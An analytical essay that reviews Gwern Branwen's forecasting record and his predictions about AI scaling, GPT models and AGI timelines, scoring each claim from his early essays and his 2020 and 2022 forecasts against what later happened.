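# Gwern Branwen's predictions about AI scaling and AGI timelines, and how they turned out

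## Who is Gwern Branwen, and how has he made and recorded forecasts?

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an essayist and independent researcher who publishes long pieces at Gwern.net on statistics, psychology, self-experiments with drugs, online black markets, anime and artificial intelligence. In AI he is best known for "The Scaling Hypothesis", a 2020 essay in which he argued that neural networks would keep becoming more capable as developers made them larger. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024), Branwen said that before he had his own site, editing Wikipedia was an apprenticeship that taught him to finish things. Patel, the podcast's host, introduced him as one of the first people to see the growth of large language models coming. Judging that description requires knowing what he wrote and when, and the dates are harder to establish than one would expect.

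### Some terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units of arithmetic, joined in layers. Each connection has a number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them a little at a time so that the network makes smaller errors on the training examples. People usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run the network.

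Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly this way.

OpenAI's GPT models are the best-known products of pretraining. GPT-1 came out in June 2018 with 117 million parameters, GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. The basic design changed little from GPT-1 to GPT-3, while the number of parameters grew about 1,500-fold. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

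### Bets, PredictionBook and the Good Judgment Project

Gwern forecast as a hobby long before AI became his main subject. On his page *Prediction Markets*, he describes sending $20 in 2003 to the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange where people bet on elections, and ending with $38 in 2008. He learned the most from a loss in 2004, when he bought shares in George W. Bush's re-election while they were cheap, then switched to John Kerry in October. He decided afterwards that he had confused what he wanted with what would happen.

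In July 2010 Gwern joined PredictionBook, a free site where users enter a claim with a due date and a probability and later mark whether it came true. He became its heaviest user. When he reviewed his results, he had made more than 1,628 predictions, of which about 383 had come due and been judged. Such a record is meant to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. He concluded that he had started out overconfident at 95% and above and underconfident between 60% and 90%.

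He calls these lessons subjective impressions and gives no table of hit rates alongside them. Fewer than a quarter of the predictions had been judged, and predictions judged early are mostly those with short deadlines. The record therefore provides some evidence about his guesses over months or a few years, but very little about those over decades.

Gwern's results in the Good Judgment Project provide an outside check on his forecasting. The project was psychologist Philip Tetlock's team in a tournament on world events that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Gwern ranked 28th of 204 forecasters in his group in the first season (roughly the top seventh), 184th of 245 in the second (roughly the bottom quarter) and 41st of 343 in the fourth (roughly the top eighth). He never saw a result for the third. He says he did badly in the second season because a clumsy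 trading interface made him lose interest. That may well be true, though elsewhere on the same page he criticizes forecasters who explain away their misses. Overall, he seems to have been good at forecasting short-range political questions when he was paying attention.

Almost none of these forecasts were about AI. His largest collection was more than 207 predictions about the then-unreleased films and manga of the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. Others covered Bitcoin, the closure of Google products, and whether the pill he had just taken was Adderall or a placebo. Of his essays with registered predictions, the closest to AI is about computer hardware. In it, he expected floods in Thailand to permanently set back progress in hard drives.

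His list of personal bets has two entries on AI. One is a 2016 offer to the economist Robin Hanson. The other is a 2024 bet, at even stakes and with no probability listed, that Mira Murati would no longer be OpenAI's chief technology officer at the end of 2025. A third entry is only indirectly about AI. In 2012 he offered to bet $1,000 against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI, and its sister organisation becoming terrorist groups within 30 years, which he gave a probability under 1%, but nobody accepted.

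On the same page, Gwern suggests a forecasting method that applies directly to AI, the "hope function". A forecaster estimates how likely an event is ever to happen and the last date by which it could, then works out how that confidence should change with each year that passes without it. Gwern gives no figures for AI, but suppose, for illustration, that AI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, spread evenly over the next 50 years. After 25 years without it, 40 of those 80 percentage points are gone. The other 40 remain, along with the 20 points for "never", so the chance that AI will ever arrive is now 40/(40 + 20), or 67%. The chance that it will arrive in the next year has meanwhile risen from 1.6% to about 2.7%. A long wait should therefore reduce confidence that AI will ever arrive rather slowly, and can do so even while the chance of it arriving in the next year rises.

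### What he thought about AI before 2019

The writing from the time consists mainly of two essays, which the site's *‘forecasting’ directory* dates to 2014, and the offer to Hanson.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern answers an argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Computational complexity theory describes how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger, and for many problems that matter in AI it grows very fast. Naam inferred that improving intelligence would also get steeply harder, so no AI could improve rapidly by designing better successors. He reckoned that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it might design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor simply by copying itself.

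Gwern argues more broadly that the theorems do not bear on the conclusion. They mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a classic intractable problem, yet programs have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Better code and more hardware also help a great deal before the growth in required computation becomes limiting. Small advantages also compound. By Gwern's calculations, a chess engine that should win 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Naam's argument requires every step to be true, so Gwern has to refute only one. Doing so removes an objection to powerful AI but leaves open whether, when and how it will arrive.

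*Technology Forecasting* began as an appendix to that essay. Gwern argues in it that a technology needs only one path that works, so critics are wrong to treat an invention as a chain of necessary steps and declare it impossible because one step is weak. The Wright brothers did not have to reproduce a bird's wing, and the disappointments of expert systems (programs that follow hand-written rules) ruled out only one approach to AI. A project with five necessary steps, each 80% likely to succeed, has about a one in three chance of success, while a project with five independent routes, each only 20% likely to succeed, has about a two in three chance.

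The essay's argument assumes that the routes to AI are independent, but they may share an obstacle and fail together. Gwern allows for physical impossibility and for steps that no one can get around, but he does not ask whether AI has such a step. In *Prediction Markets* he warns against the opposite mistake, which is to list so many separate ways for something to happen that even modest probabilities for each add up to an unreasonably high total. The essay is a good corrective to lazy pessimism, but as a forecast of AI it gives neither a probability nor a date.

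Hanson had written a book, *The Age of Em*, about an economy of brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. On 6 October 2016 Gwern offered to bet $1,000 against Hanson's $100 that the first AI would not be a brain emulation, and put the chance that it would be at under 10%. The stakes fit that estimate, because he would make money on average only if the chance were below about 9.1%. Gwern's table has "No?" in the column for whether Hanson accepted, and gives no expiry date. An undated passage of *About This Website* gives mind uploading as an example of artificial intelligence, so he may once have found the idea more plausible.

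Everything else about these years comes from Branwen's memory. In the 2024 interview he said that he came across the argument that AI depends on computing power in the mid-2000s, in the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and then on the blog of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They reasoned that computers get cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so a research group will at some point be able to afford a machine with the power of a human brain. Until then, they argued, AI research is more or less futile, but afterward researchers will find the right kind of neural network because they will have the computing power to search for it. Branwen found this last step ludicrous. He thought algorithms came from deep mathematical insight, which buying more computers would not produce, and he placed AGI well past 2050.

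AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, shook this view. Gwern remembers wondering whether it was an isolated success or the start of what Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had predicted. He doesn't recall a single moment that changed his mind, but new papers kept using bigger datasets and bigger networks, trained on two and then eight graphics chips where one had been normal, and researchers kept applying the networks to new tasks. After AlphaGo, the large reinforcement learning projects achieved little outside games, and he suspected that he and others had expected too much, until the GPT models ended that doubt.

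He now argues that computing power should come first and that insight, though it still matters, mostly follows it. His explanation answers his own old objection. Good ideas in this field often fail on the first few attempts because some minor setting is wrong. A researcher with enough computing power to make hundreds of attempts finds the version that works, and can then simplify it and learn why it worked, while one limited to a few gives up. Branwen's example is the residual network, a design that made very deep networks practical in 2015. By his account, somebody had published the idea in 1988, and it worked even then, but on too small a scale for anyone to care.

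Branwen's account may be unreliable, since he is recalling events twelve years after AlexNet and makes at least one mistake. He credits GPT-1 with the "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracked whether a product review was favourable, but OpenAI found it in a different model in 2017. Still, people who revise their memories seldom do so in a way that makes them wrong for most of a decade. His 2014 essays also fit the account. In them he treats computing power as one resource among several and never says it would be enough, which is about what one would expect from someone who was wavering.

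### Dating and scoring the claims

Gwern says a prediction needs a due date, a probability, and a statement so clear that even a hostile judge would have to accept the outcome. Most of what he has written about AI lacks at least one of these. He acknowledged the difficulty after his first thousand or so entries on PredictionBook, writing, "Most of my beliefs are not even falsifiable".

The other difficulty is that he rewrites his essays in place. In *About This Website* he recommends never finishing anything and keeping "perpetual drafts" that one improves over decades. This makes the essays useful for reference but poor evidence of what he thought at the time. The complexity essay is dated 2014 but mentions AlphaGo (2016), AlphaZero (2017) and AlphaFold 2 (2020), and its Carlsen example uses a chess engine from 2016. The passage closest to an argument for scale, which compares animals by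 their number of neurons, cites a work from 2015. "The Scaling Hypothesis" is dated 2020 but cites papers from 2021. Even the interview transcript on his site has later remarks in square brackets.

A sentence on Gwern.net therefore doesn't prove that he held the view in the year shown at the top of the page. Proving that requires an archived copy, a dated forum post, or an issue of his newsletter. *June 2014 News* (2014), for instance, summarizes that month's changes to the site, including a trial of caffeine pills. His *Changelog* shows that he was retraining GPT-2 to write poetry in March 2019, a month after its release, and that he set up a forum for research on scaling in October 2020. Entries like these show that he was paying attention early, but not what he expected to happen.

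Each claim about AI gets one of five verdicts, an editorial judgement unless the text names another judge. Gwern's earlier record has an example of each:

- *Right*: events bore out the claim in substance, and by the deadline if it had one. Gwern held that complexity theorems would not keep AI from doing well on formally intractable problems. Naam's own example was protein folding, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.
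- *Partly right*: a substantial part came true and a substantial part did not. Gwern expected Knol, Google's rival to Wikipedia, to die in 2012 or 2013, and it did, but he also expected its articles to stay public, and they did not.
- *Wrong*: events went against the claim, or the deadline passed without the event. His early disbelief in Moravec's argument belongs here, on the strength of his own account. For a claim with a probability, the label applies only if he had put the odds on the wrong side of even, since an event that he rated at 5% will sometimes happen.
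- *Undecided*: the claim is clear enough to test, but the outcome is still open or in dispute. The offer to Hanson stands here, because the two never fixed what would count as the first AI. The evidence is heavily on Gwern's side: the most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and nobody has emulated a human brain.
- *Too vague to score*: no outcome would clearly count against the claim. In *About This Website* Gwern gives a "non-trivial probability" to massive change during the 21st century from AI, nanotechnology or something else, and it is hard to imagine a century that would refute him.

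## Did he foresee what larger language models would do?

Gwern could see in 2019 that bigger language models wrote better, but by his own account GPT-3 still took him by surprise.

He spent much of that year retraining GPT-2 to write verse. OpenAI had at first released only the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, and he trained it further on about three million lines of poetry from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The blogger Scott Alexander had already tried the unmodified model and got neither rhyme nor metre. He assumed that a program with no access to sound could not learn them. He retracted this in Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* because Gwern's version produced both. That version was the same size as the original, so the improvement came from the extra poetry.

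Gwern moved to larger versions of GPT-2 as OpenAI released them, and ended the year with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* he complains that the smaller models, which were all he had at the time, limited the quality of the poems. Later, in *GPT 3*, he roughly estimated how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing. It took a few hundred from the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 from the largest, and three to five from GPT-3. These are one reader's impressions, but they probably understate the gain, because his GPT-2 models had special training on poetry and GPT-3 had none.

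His complaint was about better poems, though. GPT-3's new ability was picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot learning (Gwern calls it meta-learning).

### Why size should bring new abilities

Gwern explained this after the fact in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he began in May 2020 and extended over the following months. He starts with what a network has to learn in order to predict text. One can measure its error in bits per character, where each bit saved halves the number of characters the network is in effect choosing between. Gwern's figures are illustrative, and come from watching small networks train:

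| Error, in bits per character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader knows |

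A language model makes the easy gains first, and its remaining errors are rare and hard to remove. Suppose a sentence begins "Janelle ate some ice cream, because" and the next word is "he" or "she". A network that always gets the pronoun right scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead improves the score even less. Gwern concludes that removing the last small part of the error requires most of what people mean by understanding.

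Gwern accepts that a network will memorise sums at first, because a small table of them is simpler than a procedure for addition. But there are about eight billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and the table grows with every new sum while the procedure stays the same size. With enough varied data, the procedure becomes the simpler way to predict the text. He thinks the same happens with whole tasks. The internet contains so many kinds of task that learning each one separately would take too much capacity, so the network learns a general way to work out the current task from the text in front of it. GPT-2 was apparently too small or undertrained to do this, but GPT-3 was not.

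From this Gwern arrives at the scaling hypothesis: simple networks, made large enough and trained on enough varied data, will reach general intelligence.

Branwen had known for years the argument that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but he hadn't believed it. He thought getting near perfection might take more text than exists, or a network too large to build. He compares the idea to theoretical algorithms that can solve every problem but need a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3 changed his mind because its new abilities had cost only a few million dollars to produce.

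He admits he was surprised. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters than 175 billion. GPT-2's successors from other companies had also led him to think that the returns to size were starting to diminish, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. His earlier forecast was therefore wrong on the essay's central question.

### The scaling law, and a slip in the arithmetic

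Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published the relevant measurements in January 2020. They found that a language model's error falls as a fixed power of the compute used to train it, so long as the builders divide that compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by only 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20).

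OpenAI's fit for GPT-3 was nearly the same: error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is compute in days of work by a machine doing 10^15 operations a second. GPT-3 used 3,640 such days, which gives an error of 1.73. Gwern calculated that a model with a thousand times the compute would have an error of about 1.24, which is 28% lower.

He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, from 3.3, and asked what another cut of about 30% would bring. GPT-3 can't have halved the error, because under the scaling law that would have taken about a million times GPT-2's compute, and GPT-3 used something like a hundred times. He seems to have mixed units, giving GPT-2's error in base-2 logarithms and GPT-3's in natural ones. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's error was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by a quarter. The mistake weakened his case, because if a cut of a quarter was enough to produce few-shot learning,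 the further 28% he asked about would be a second step of about the same size.

What would that second step produce? His answer was "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did.

### When would a model predict text as well as a person?

In a footnote, Gwern tried to estimate how far GPT-3 was from human performance, but the data were poor. One of the few usable benchmarks was LAMBADA, which tests whether a reader can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires following the whole passage. OpenAI had given a human score for it without citing a source. Gwern's best guess was that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which put people at 0.86 on the scale where GPT-3 scored 1.73. By the formula, closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

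He then calculated that if the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, somebody would reach that point in 2027. If developers instead waited for the price to halve every 16 months, a project costing $10 trillion in 2020 would cost about $1 billion in 2038. He called the exercise irresponsible, and took the 2027 date as a good reason to expect the doubling to stop.

Lukas Finnveden, who had also extrapolated from GPT-3's results, objected that Gwern took the gap to human level from LAMBADA but the rate of improvement from text in general. Error on LAMBADA was falling much faster than that. Finnveden estimated that the benchmarks closest to plain text prediction would reach human level at about 10^27 operations if their own trends held, and that LAMBADA would need about 10^30 if its improvement slowed to the general rate. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23, so these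 estimates are a few thousand and a few million times its compute.

A worse problem with the human figure is that GPT-3 may already have beaten it. An error of 1.73 in natural units is 2.5 bits for each chunk of text, and a chunk averages around four characters, so GPT-3 was already at roughly 0.6 bits per character, below Gwern's figure of 0.7 for people. The texts differ, so the comparison is loose, but a direct test also favored the models. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people and models guess the next chunk of the same web text, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3.

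This prediction was wrong. Its calculation assumes that people were better than language models at predicting text, which was probably false. This also weakens Gwern's larger claim that a model matching people at prediction would have to understand everything they understand. GPT-3 plainly did not. It could predict text better than people by learning thousands of small regularities that they never bother to learn, and still lose track of a story.

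### The forecasts one can check

**Gwern predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be useful and affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million.** He was partly right. Developers have since built useful models with a trillion parameters or more, some of them within that budget. But those with public designs are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each chunk of text. Gwern had said in the same essay that such models were not comparable to "dense" models like GPT-3, which use every parameter each time, and that they probably would not learn the same interesting things. Developers of dense models mostly stayed below a trillion parameters and used the compute to train on more data.

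**Models would match people on WinoGrande by 10 trillion parameters.** This was *right*, but too cautious. WinoGrande tests common sense by asking which of two people or things fills the blank in a sentence. GPT-3 scored about 78%, and people score 94%. In 2022, Google's ST-MoE scored about 96% with 269 billion parameters. However, it had trained on the benchmark's practice examples, and GPT-3 had not.

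**A model 100 times the scale of GPT-3 would show human-like performance in many domains.** This was *right*, if one counts it as a forecast. Gwern made the claim sarcastically, mocking researchers who would think such a model too expensive at a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's cost (about $20 million in 1946 money, or roughly $250 million in 2020 money). GPT-4 used around 70 times GPT-3's compute by outside estimates, cost more than $100 million according to OpenAI's chief executive, and did well on many professional and school exams.

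**Pretraining would be the base, with reinforcement learning on top.** *Right.* Gwern borrowed an image from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who compared learning from raw data to a cake, learning from labelled examples to the icing, and reinforcement learning to the cherry. In 2020 many researchers still trained agents from scratch on games. Gwern expected large pretrained models to supply the knowledge of the world that those agents lacked. ChatGPT and its successors were pretrained first, then trained on labelled examples, and then trained with reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training in reasoning models.

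**Gwern predicted that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and he was wrong.** He thought that Google and DeepMind had the people, money and hardware, but did not believe in scaling and were too proud to change course in time. For a while this looked accurate. On 26 October 2020, he noted that five months after GPT-3, nobody else had built a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters. But DeepMind announced the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2021, and Google followed with a 540-billion-parameter model four months later. After ChatGPT, every large technology company joined in.

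Elsewhere in the essay he asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards a network 100 times larger, trained on video and text and driving an agent that practises thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 he added "Roughly, yes" in brackets. He deserves credit for describing the possibility so well, but he had bet against it, mainly because he underestimated how fast people change their minds when a competitor is making money.

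### Letters, digits and rhyme

Gwern's most specific technical claim was about why GPT-3 could write a good parody of Hemingway but was poor at rhymes, puns, anagrams and sums with large numbers. In *GPT 3* he blamed byte-pair encoding, which compresses text into numbers before the model receives it. The encoding has about 51,000 chunks of text. A common word is one chunk, and a rarer word is split into several. Two words that rhyme may have no chunk in common, and 70710 may be a single chunk while a neighbouring number is two or three. The model therefore has to work out spelling and digits indirectly, from how the chunks are used in text.

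The idea came partly from the blogger nostalgebraist, who had written about the strange way GPT-2 splits text and then discussed its effect on arithmetic in *bpe blues +*. Gwern had read the earlier work but had not been sure it mattered, since GPT-2 was bad at so many things anyway.

One can test the explanation by changing only the format of the text. Putting commas in long numbers forces the encoding to cut them into groups of at most three digits. Matt Brockman tried this on thousands of sums, and GPT-3's accuracy rose several-fold. Putting spaces between letters made it better at anagrams and let it solve a letter puzzle (if abc becomes abcd, what does ijk become?) that it failed without them. Gwern also tried to improve its rhymes by spelling out the sounds in several ways, including the International Phonetic Alphabet, but none produced a breakthrough.

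He nevertheless predicted that if the encoding was what kept GPT-3 from rhyming, no clever prompt would make it rhyme fluently and more scale would bring only minor gains. Gopher fitted the prediction, since it was larger and still could not write rhyming verse. GPT-4 did not fit it, since it rhymes readily even though it also encodes text in chunks. GPT-4 may have memorised which words rhyme, as Gwern thought GPT-3 had begun to do, but he had expected such memorisation to remain limited.

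His predictions about digits and letters have held up better. OpenAI's encoding for GPT-4 splits every number into groups of at most three digits, and Meta's first Llama models took digits one at a time. GPT-4 still failed when *Wired* asked it for six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. He was *partly right*. The encoding caused much of the trouble, but scale overcame more of it than he expected.

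### What others expected

The most careful doubter was again nostalgebraist, who accepted most of Gwern's argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). The blogger agreed that error would keep falling, that it might eventually fall as low as it could go, and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but disagreed about how quickly this would happen. If the important abilities appear only when the last small part of the error is removed, a model might need 10^100 times the compute rather than ten times.

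GPT-3's success at few-shot learning was the main evidence that it would go faster, and nost thought that evidence weak. A larger model may do better because it has improved at the task itself, or because it has improved at identifying which task the examples show. On most of the benchmarks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. The post, drafted in July 2021, predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and their abstract reasoning would achieve little.

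That last part is wrong. Models now work through mathematics and programming problems that GPT-2 could not have begun. Reinforcement learning and longer computation before answering account for some of this, so size alone did not refute the prediction, but GPT-4 had gone well past GPT-3 before either contributed much to reasoning. When the post appeared that November, its author no longer endorsed all of it. The point about measurement was right, because prompting does confuse ability with guessing what the questioner wants. Gwern relied on half of that point whenever he told critics that a failed prompt proves nothing.

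He had in mind the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, among others. In January 2020, Marcus published a list of everyday questions that GPT-2 got wrong, which he took as evidence that predicting text does not produce understanding. Later that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3, but they searched for failures through a text-adventure game built on the model. According to Gwern's page, GPT-3 solved half of the failed questions when Douglas Summers-Stay put them to it directly. That result is a good reply to their method, but GPT-3 still failed the other half. Later models no longer fail most of Marcus's examples. His broader complaint, that these systems are unreliable and state falsehoods fluently, has held up much better.

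A commenter on the forum LessWrong has a better record on GPT-3 than Gwern. On 21 March 2019, the commenter guessed that the model would appear in 2020, have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and be trained on about 400 gigabytes of text. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. The commenter wrongly expected the training data to include pictures and the public not to hear of the model until 2021. Gwern's own figure of 100 billion parameters is known only from what he wrote afterwards.

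AI researchers as a group were slower than Gwern to foresee what larger models would do. He wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that they had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens". When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2016, their median guess was that AI would be able to write a high-school essay worth a good mark by about 2026. GPT-4 could do it in 2023. Respondents also gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. When the survey was repeated in 2022, two years after GPT-3, that date had moved only to 2059. However, the researchers gave dates for their predictions, which Gwern mostly did not do in his essay.

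Others challenged him because they found GPT-3 less surprising than he did. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2021, one commenter plotted years of scores on the Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that the trend measured the wrong thing. He argued that nobody looking at the curve in 2018 could have said how low the error had to fall before a model would begin to learn from examples or write useful code, and that nobody could say what further drops would bring. He suspected that the smooth line was an average over hundreds of separate abilities, each of which arrives fairly suddenly.

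He was right that no one could tell from the scaling curve which abilities were coming. But his opponents asked why, if jumps were so common, he and those who agreed with him could not name one in advance and bet on it, and he had no good answer. They also pointed out that one can extrapolate scores on particular tasks instead of general error, as he had done successfully with WinoGrande. And his own account of byte-pair encoding partly explains GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic, a favourite example of a jump. A model that has to decode the digits before it can add them will seem unable to add until it has learned to decode them.

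## How did his 2022 forecasts for the next two years turn out?

Gwern came closest to naming developments in advance in a post at the end of May 2022, on the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper. He posted it on r/mlscaling, the Reddit forum he had started for research on scaling, and titled the copy on his own site *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. In it he gave a long list of predictions for the next two years. He attached no probabilities and called the post hasty, but the predictions have a deadline of May 2024, and the Reddit original shows when he made them. The notes he has added since, some marked 2025, are in square brackets, so readers can tell them apart from the forecasts.

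| Forecast of May 2022 | By May 2024 | By December 2026 | Gwern's later note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies will fear bad publicity too much to give the public direct access to their models | Google, Microsoft and Meta had all done so | They compete to sign up users | "The most important wrong prediction" | Wrong |
| Google's PaLM will remain the largest dense model | No larger one in public | One larger but barely trained exception | None | Right |
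| Video generation will be next to fall | OpenAI had shown Sora, but not released it | Several companies sell it | None | Right |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio had | Both still operate | They "of course got sued" | Right |
| Deep learning will take over data in tables | Decision trees were still the usual choice | Pretrained networks do best on small tables | "Largely true" | Partly right |
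| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples | Nobody had shown it | Still unproven | "Not yet proven" | Wrong |
| DeepMind's Gato will grow into a general agent | No such successor | General agents exist, built on language models | "Unknown" | Wrong |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week | More than 500,000 a week | None | Wrong |
| Automated theorem proving may be near a sudden advance | Strong results in Olympiad geometry | Olympiad gold, then the Riemann hypothesis | None | Partly right |
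| China is "overrated probably" | Far fewer notable models than the US | The best open models are Chinese, but trail the American leaders | None | Partly right |

### The models arrived, and so did the public

In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a dense network with 540 billion parameters. Gwern expected developers to stop at that size because of a result DeepMind had published a few days earlier with its Chinchilla model. DeepMind found that as developers use more compute, they should increase parameters and data together, at about 20 chunks of text per parameter. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion chunks, or 1.4 per parameter.

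Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per chunk, so PaLM used 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Under DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have trained a network of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion chunks. Developers responded by training on more data per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and used about 15 times PaLM's compute to train on about 15 trillion chunks. That same month, a Chinese team released Tele-FLM-1T, a dense model with a trillion parameters, but trained it only briefly at full size. OpenAI and Google no longer publish their designs, so the verdict covers only models whose size is public.

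Gwern also predicted that fully trained models of PaLM's size would have new abilities, but that the world might not learn what they were because so few people would get to try them. He thought the large companies were "too terrified of PR" to give more people access. He expected them to use their models out of sight, to reorder search results or answer simple questions, while startups built the striking applications.

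This described Google accurately in 2022 and for nearly four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. Entrepreneur reported that when an employee asked at a staff meeting that December whether this was a missed opportunity, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, cited "reputational risk" and the need to be more conservative than a small startup. According to Gizmodo, he and chief executive Sundar Pichai worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people lose trust in Google's other products. Two months later Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The fear proved reasonable, since a factual error in Bard's first advertisement contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in the parent company's market value, but Google still opened Bard to the public the next month.

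This was a serious mistake. ChatGPT was a modest improvement on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Gwern had correctly expected to keep getting better. A reader who believed every technical forecast in the post would have expected the new models but been unprepared for what followed, because that depended on who could use them. The mistake also affected other forecasts on the list. Millions of people did get to try the new models, and by Gwern's own account, work on Gato stopped because Pichai merged Google's two AI labs and had them build a rival to ChatGPT.

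Gwern says he does not feel bad about this one. He calls ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that frightened the United States into the space race, and argues that nobody can predict such moments, since even OpenAI did not expect this one. There is strong evidence for his claim about OpenAI. Willison (2023) quotes an account in *The Atlantic* of a betting pool among OpenAI's staff on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days. In interviews that Willison (2025) collects, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman recalls expecting ChatGPT to gain a following but nothing like mainstream popularity.

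However, Gwern's prediction that the large companies would stay cautious for two years could have failed even without ChatGPT, because any sufficiently popular product from a less cautious rival could have ended that caution. Competitive pressure was visible before the launch. According to a newspaper report that Willison summarizes in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. If, for illustration, there was a 3% chance each month that a rival's hit would force the large companies to respond, the chance over 24 months would be about 52%. Gwern forecast in the same post that the period would probably bring at least one "who ordered that?" surprise, but he didn't allow for one in his prediction about the large companies.

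In *Prediction Markets*, he sets a strict rule for such cases: "If your predictions can't handle normal exogenous events, then they are still wrong." He had already made a mistake of this kind in his 2020 essay, where he thought an arms race unlikely. His defence excuses him for not foreseeing ChatGPT, but not for assuming so confidently that nothing like it would happen.

### Cars, agents and proofs

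Gwern predicted that self-driving cars would make no major progress, however well the rest of robotics did. He argued that a car could not carry enough computing power to run the largest models, and that the last fractions of a percent of safety would remain out of reach. He also thought the existing companies were too timid and had invested too much in old hardware, so if anyone succeeded, it might be a brash startup starting from scratch.

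Instead it was Waymo, which had started as a Google project in 2009. Shibu (2024) reported in *Waymo’s Driverless Robotaxi Fleet Is Making 50,000 Trips Per Week* that Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in three American cities just before Gwern's deadline, about five times as many as a year earlier. One could argue that service in three cities was not yet major progress, but Waymo's growth since then clearly is. California's regulator counted about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in that state alone in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

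Gwern was right that safety would be the main obstacle. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several cars drove into a construction closure, and that the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo kept driving on city streets. Gwern has added one note to this passage, in 2025, confirming that Japanese carmakers are still pushing hydrogen.

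Gato, which DeepMind had unveiled that month, was a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gwern expected a larger version to write code, hold conversations, fill in web forms and control robots. He also expected its owner to keep it to itself, asking why anyone would sell text by the chunk when they could "sell employees". He allowed that there might still be nothing in two years, which was nearly right. DeepMind's RoboCat, built on Gato in 2023, only controlled robot arms. The general agents of 2026 grew out of chatbots, and their makers rent them to anyone.

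He was also wrong about adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke had proved in 2021 that a network can fit n pictures of d numbers each with about n parameters, but needs roughly n × d to fit them smoothly, so that small changes to a picture cannot change the answer much. Gwern took this as a sign that the largest networks would become robust with no further research. But the theorem shows only that robust networks have to be large, so a large network may still not be robust. In his 2025 note he explains that researchers dropped the question, partly because they had turned to small models.

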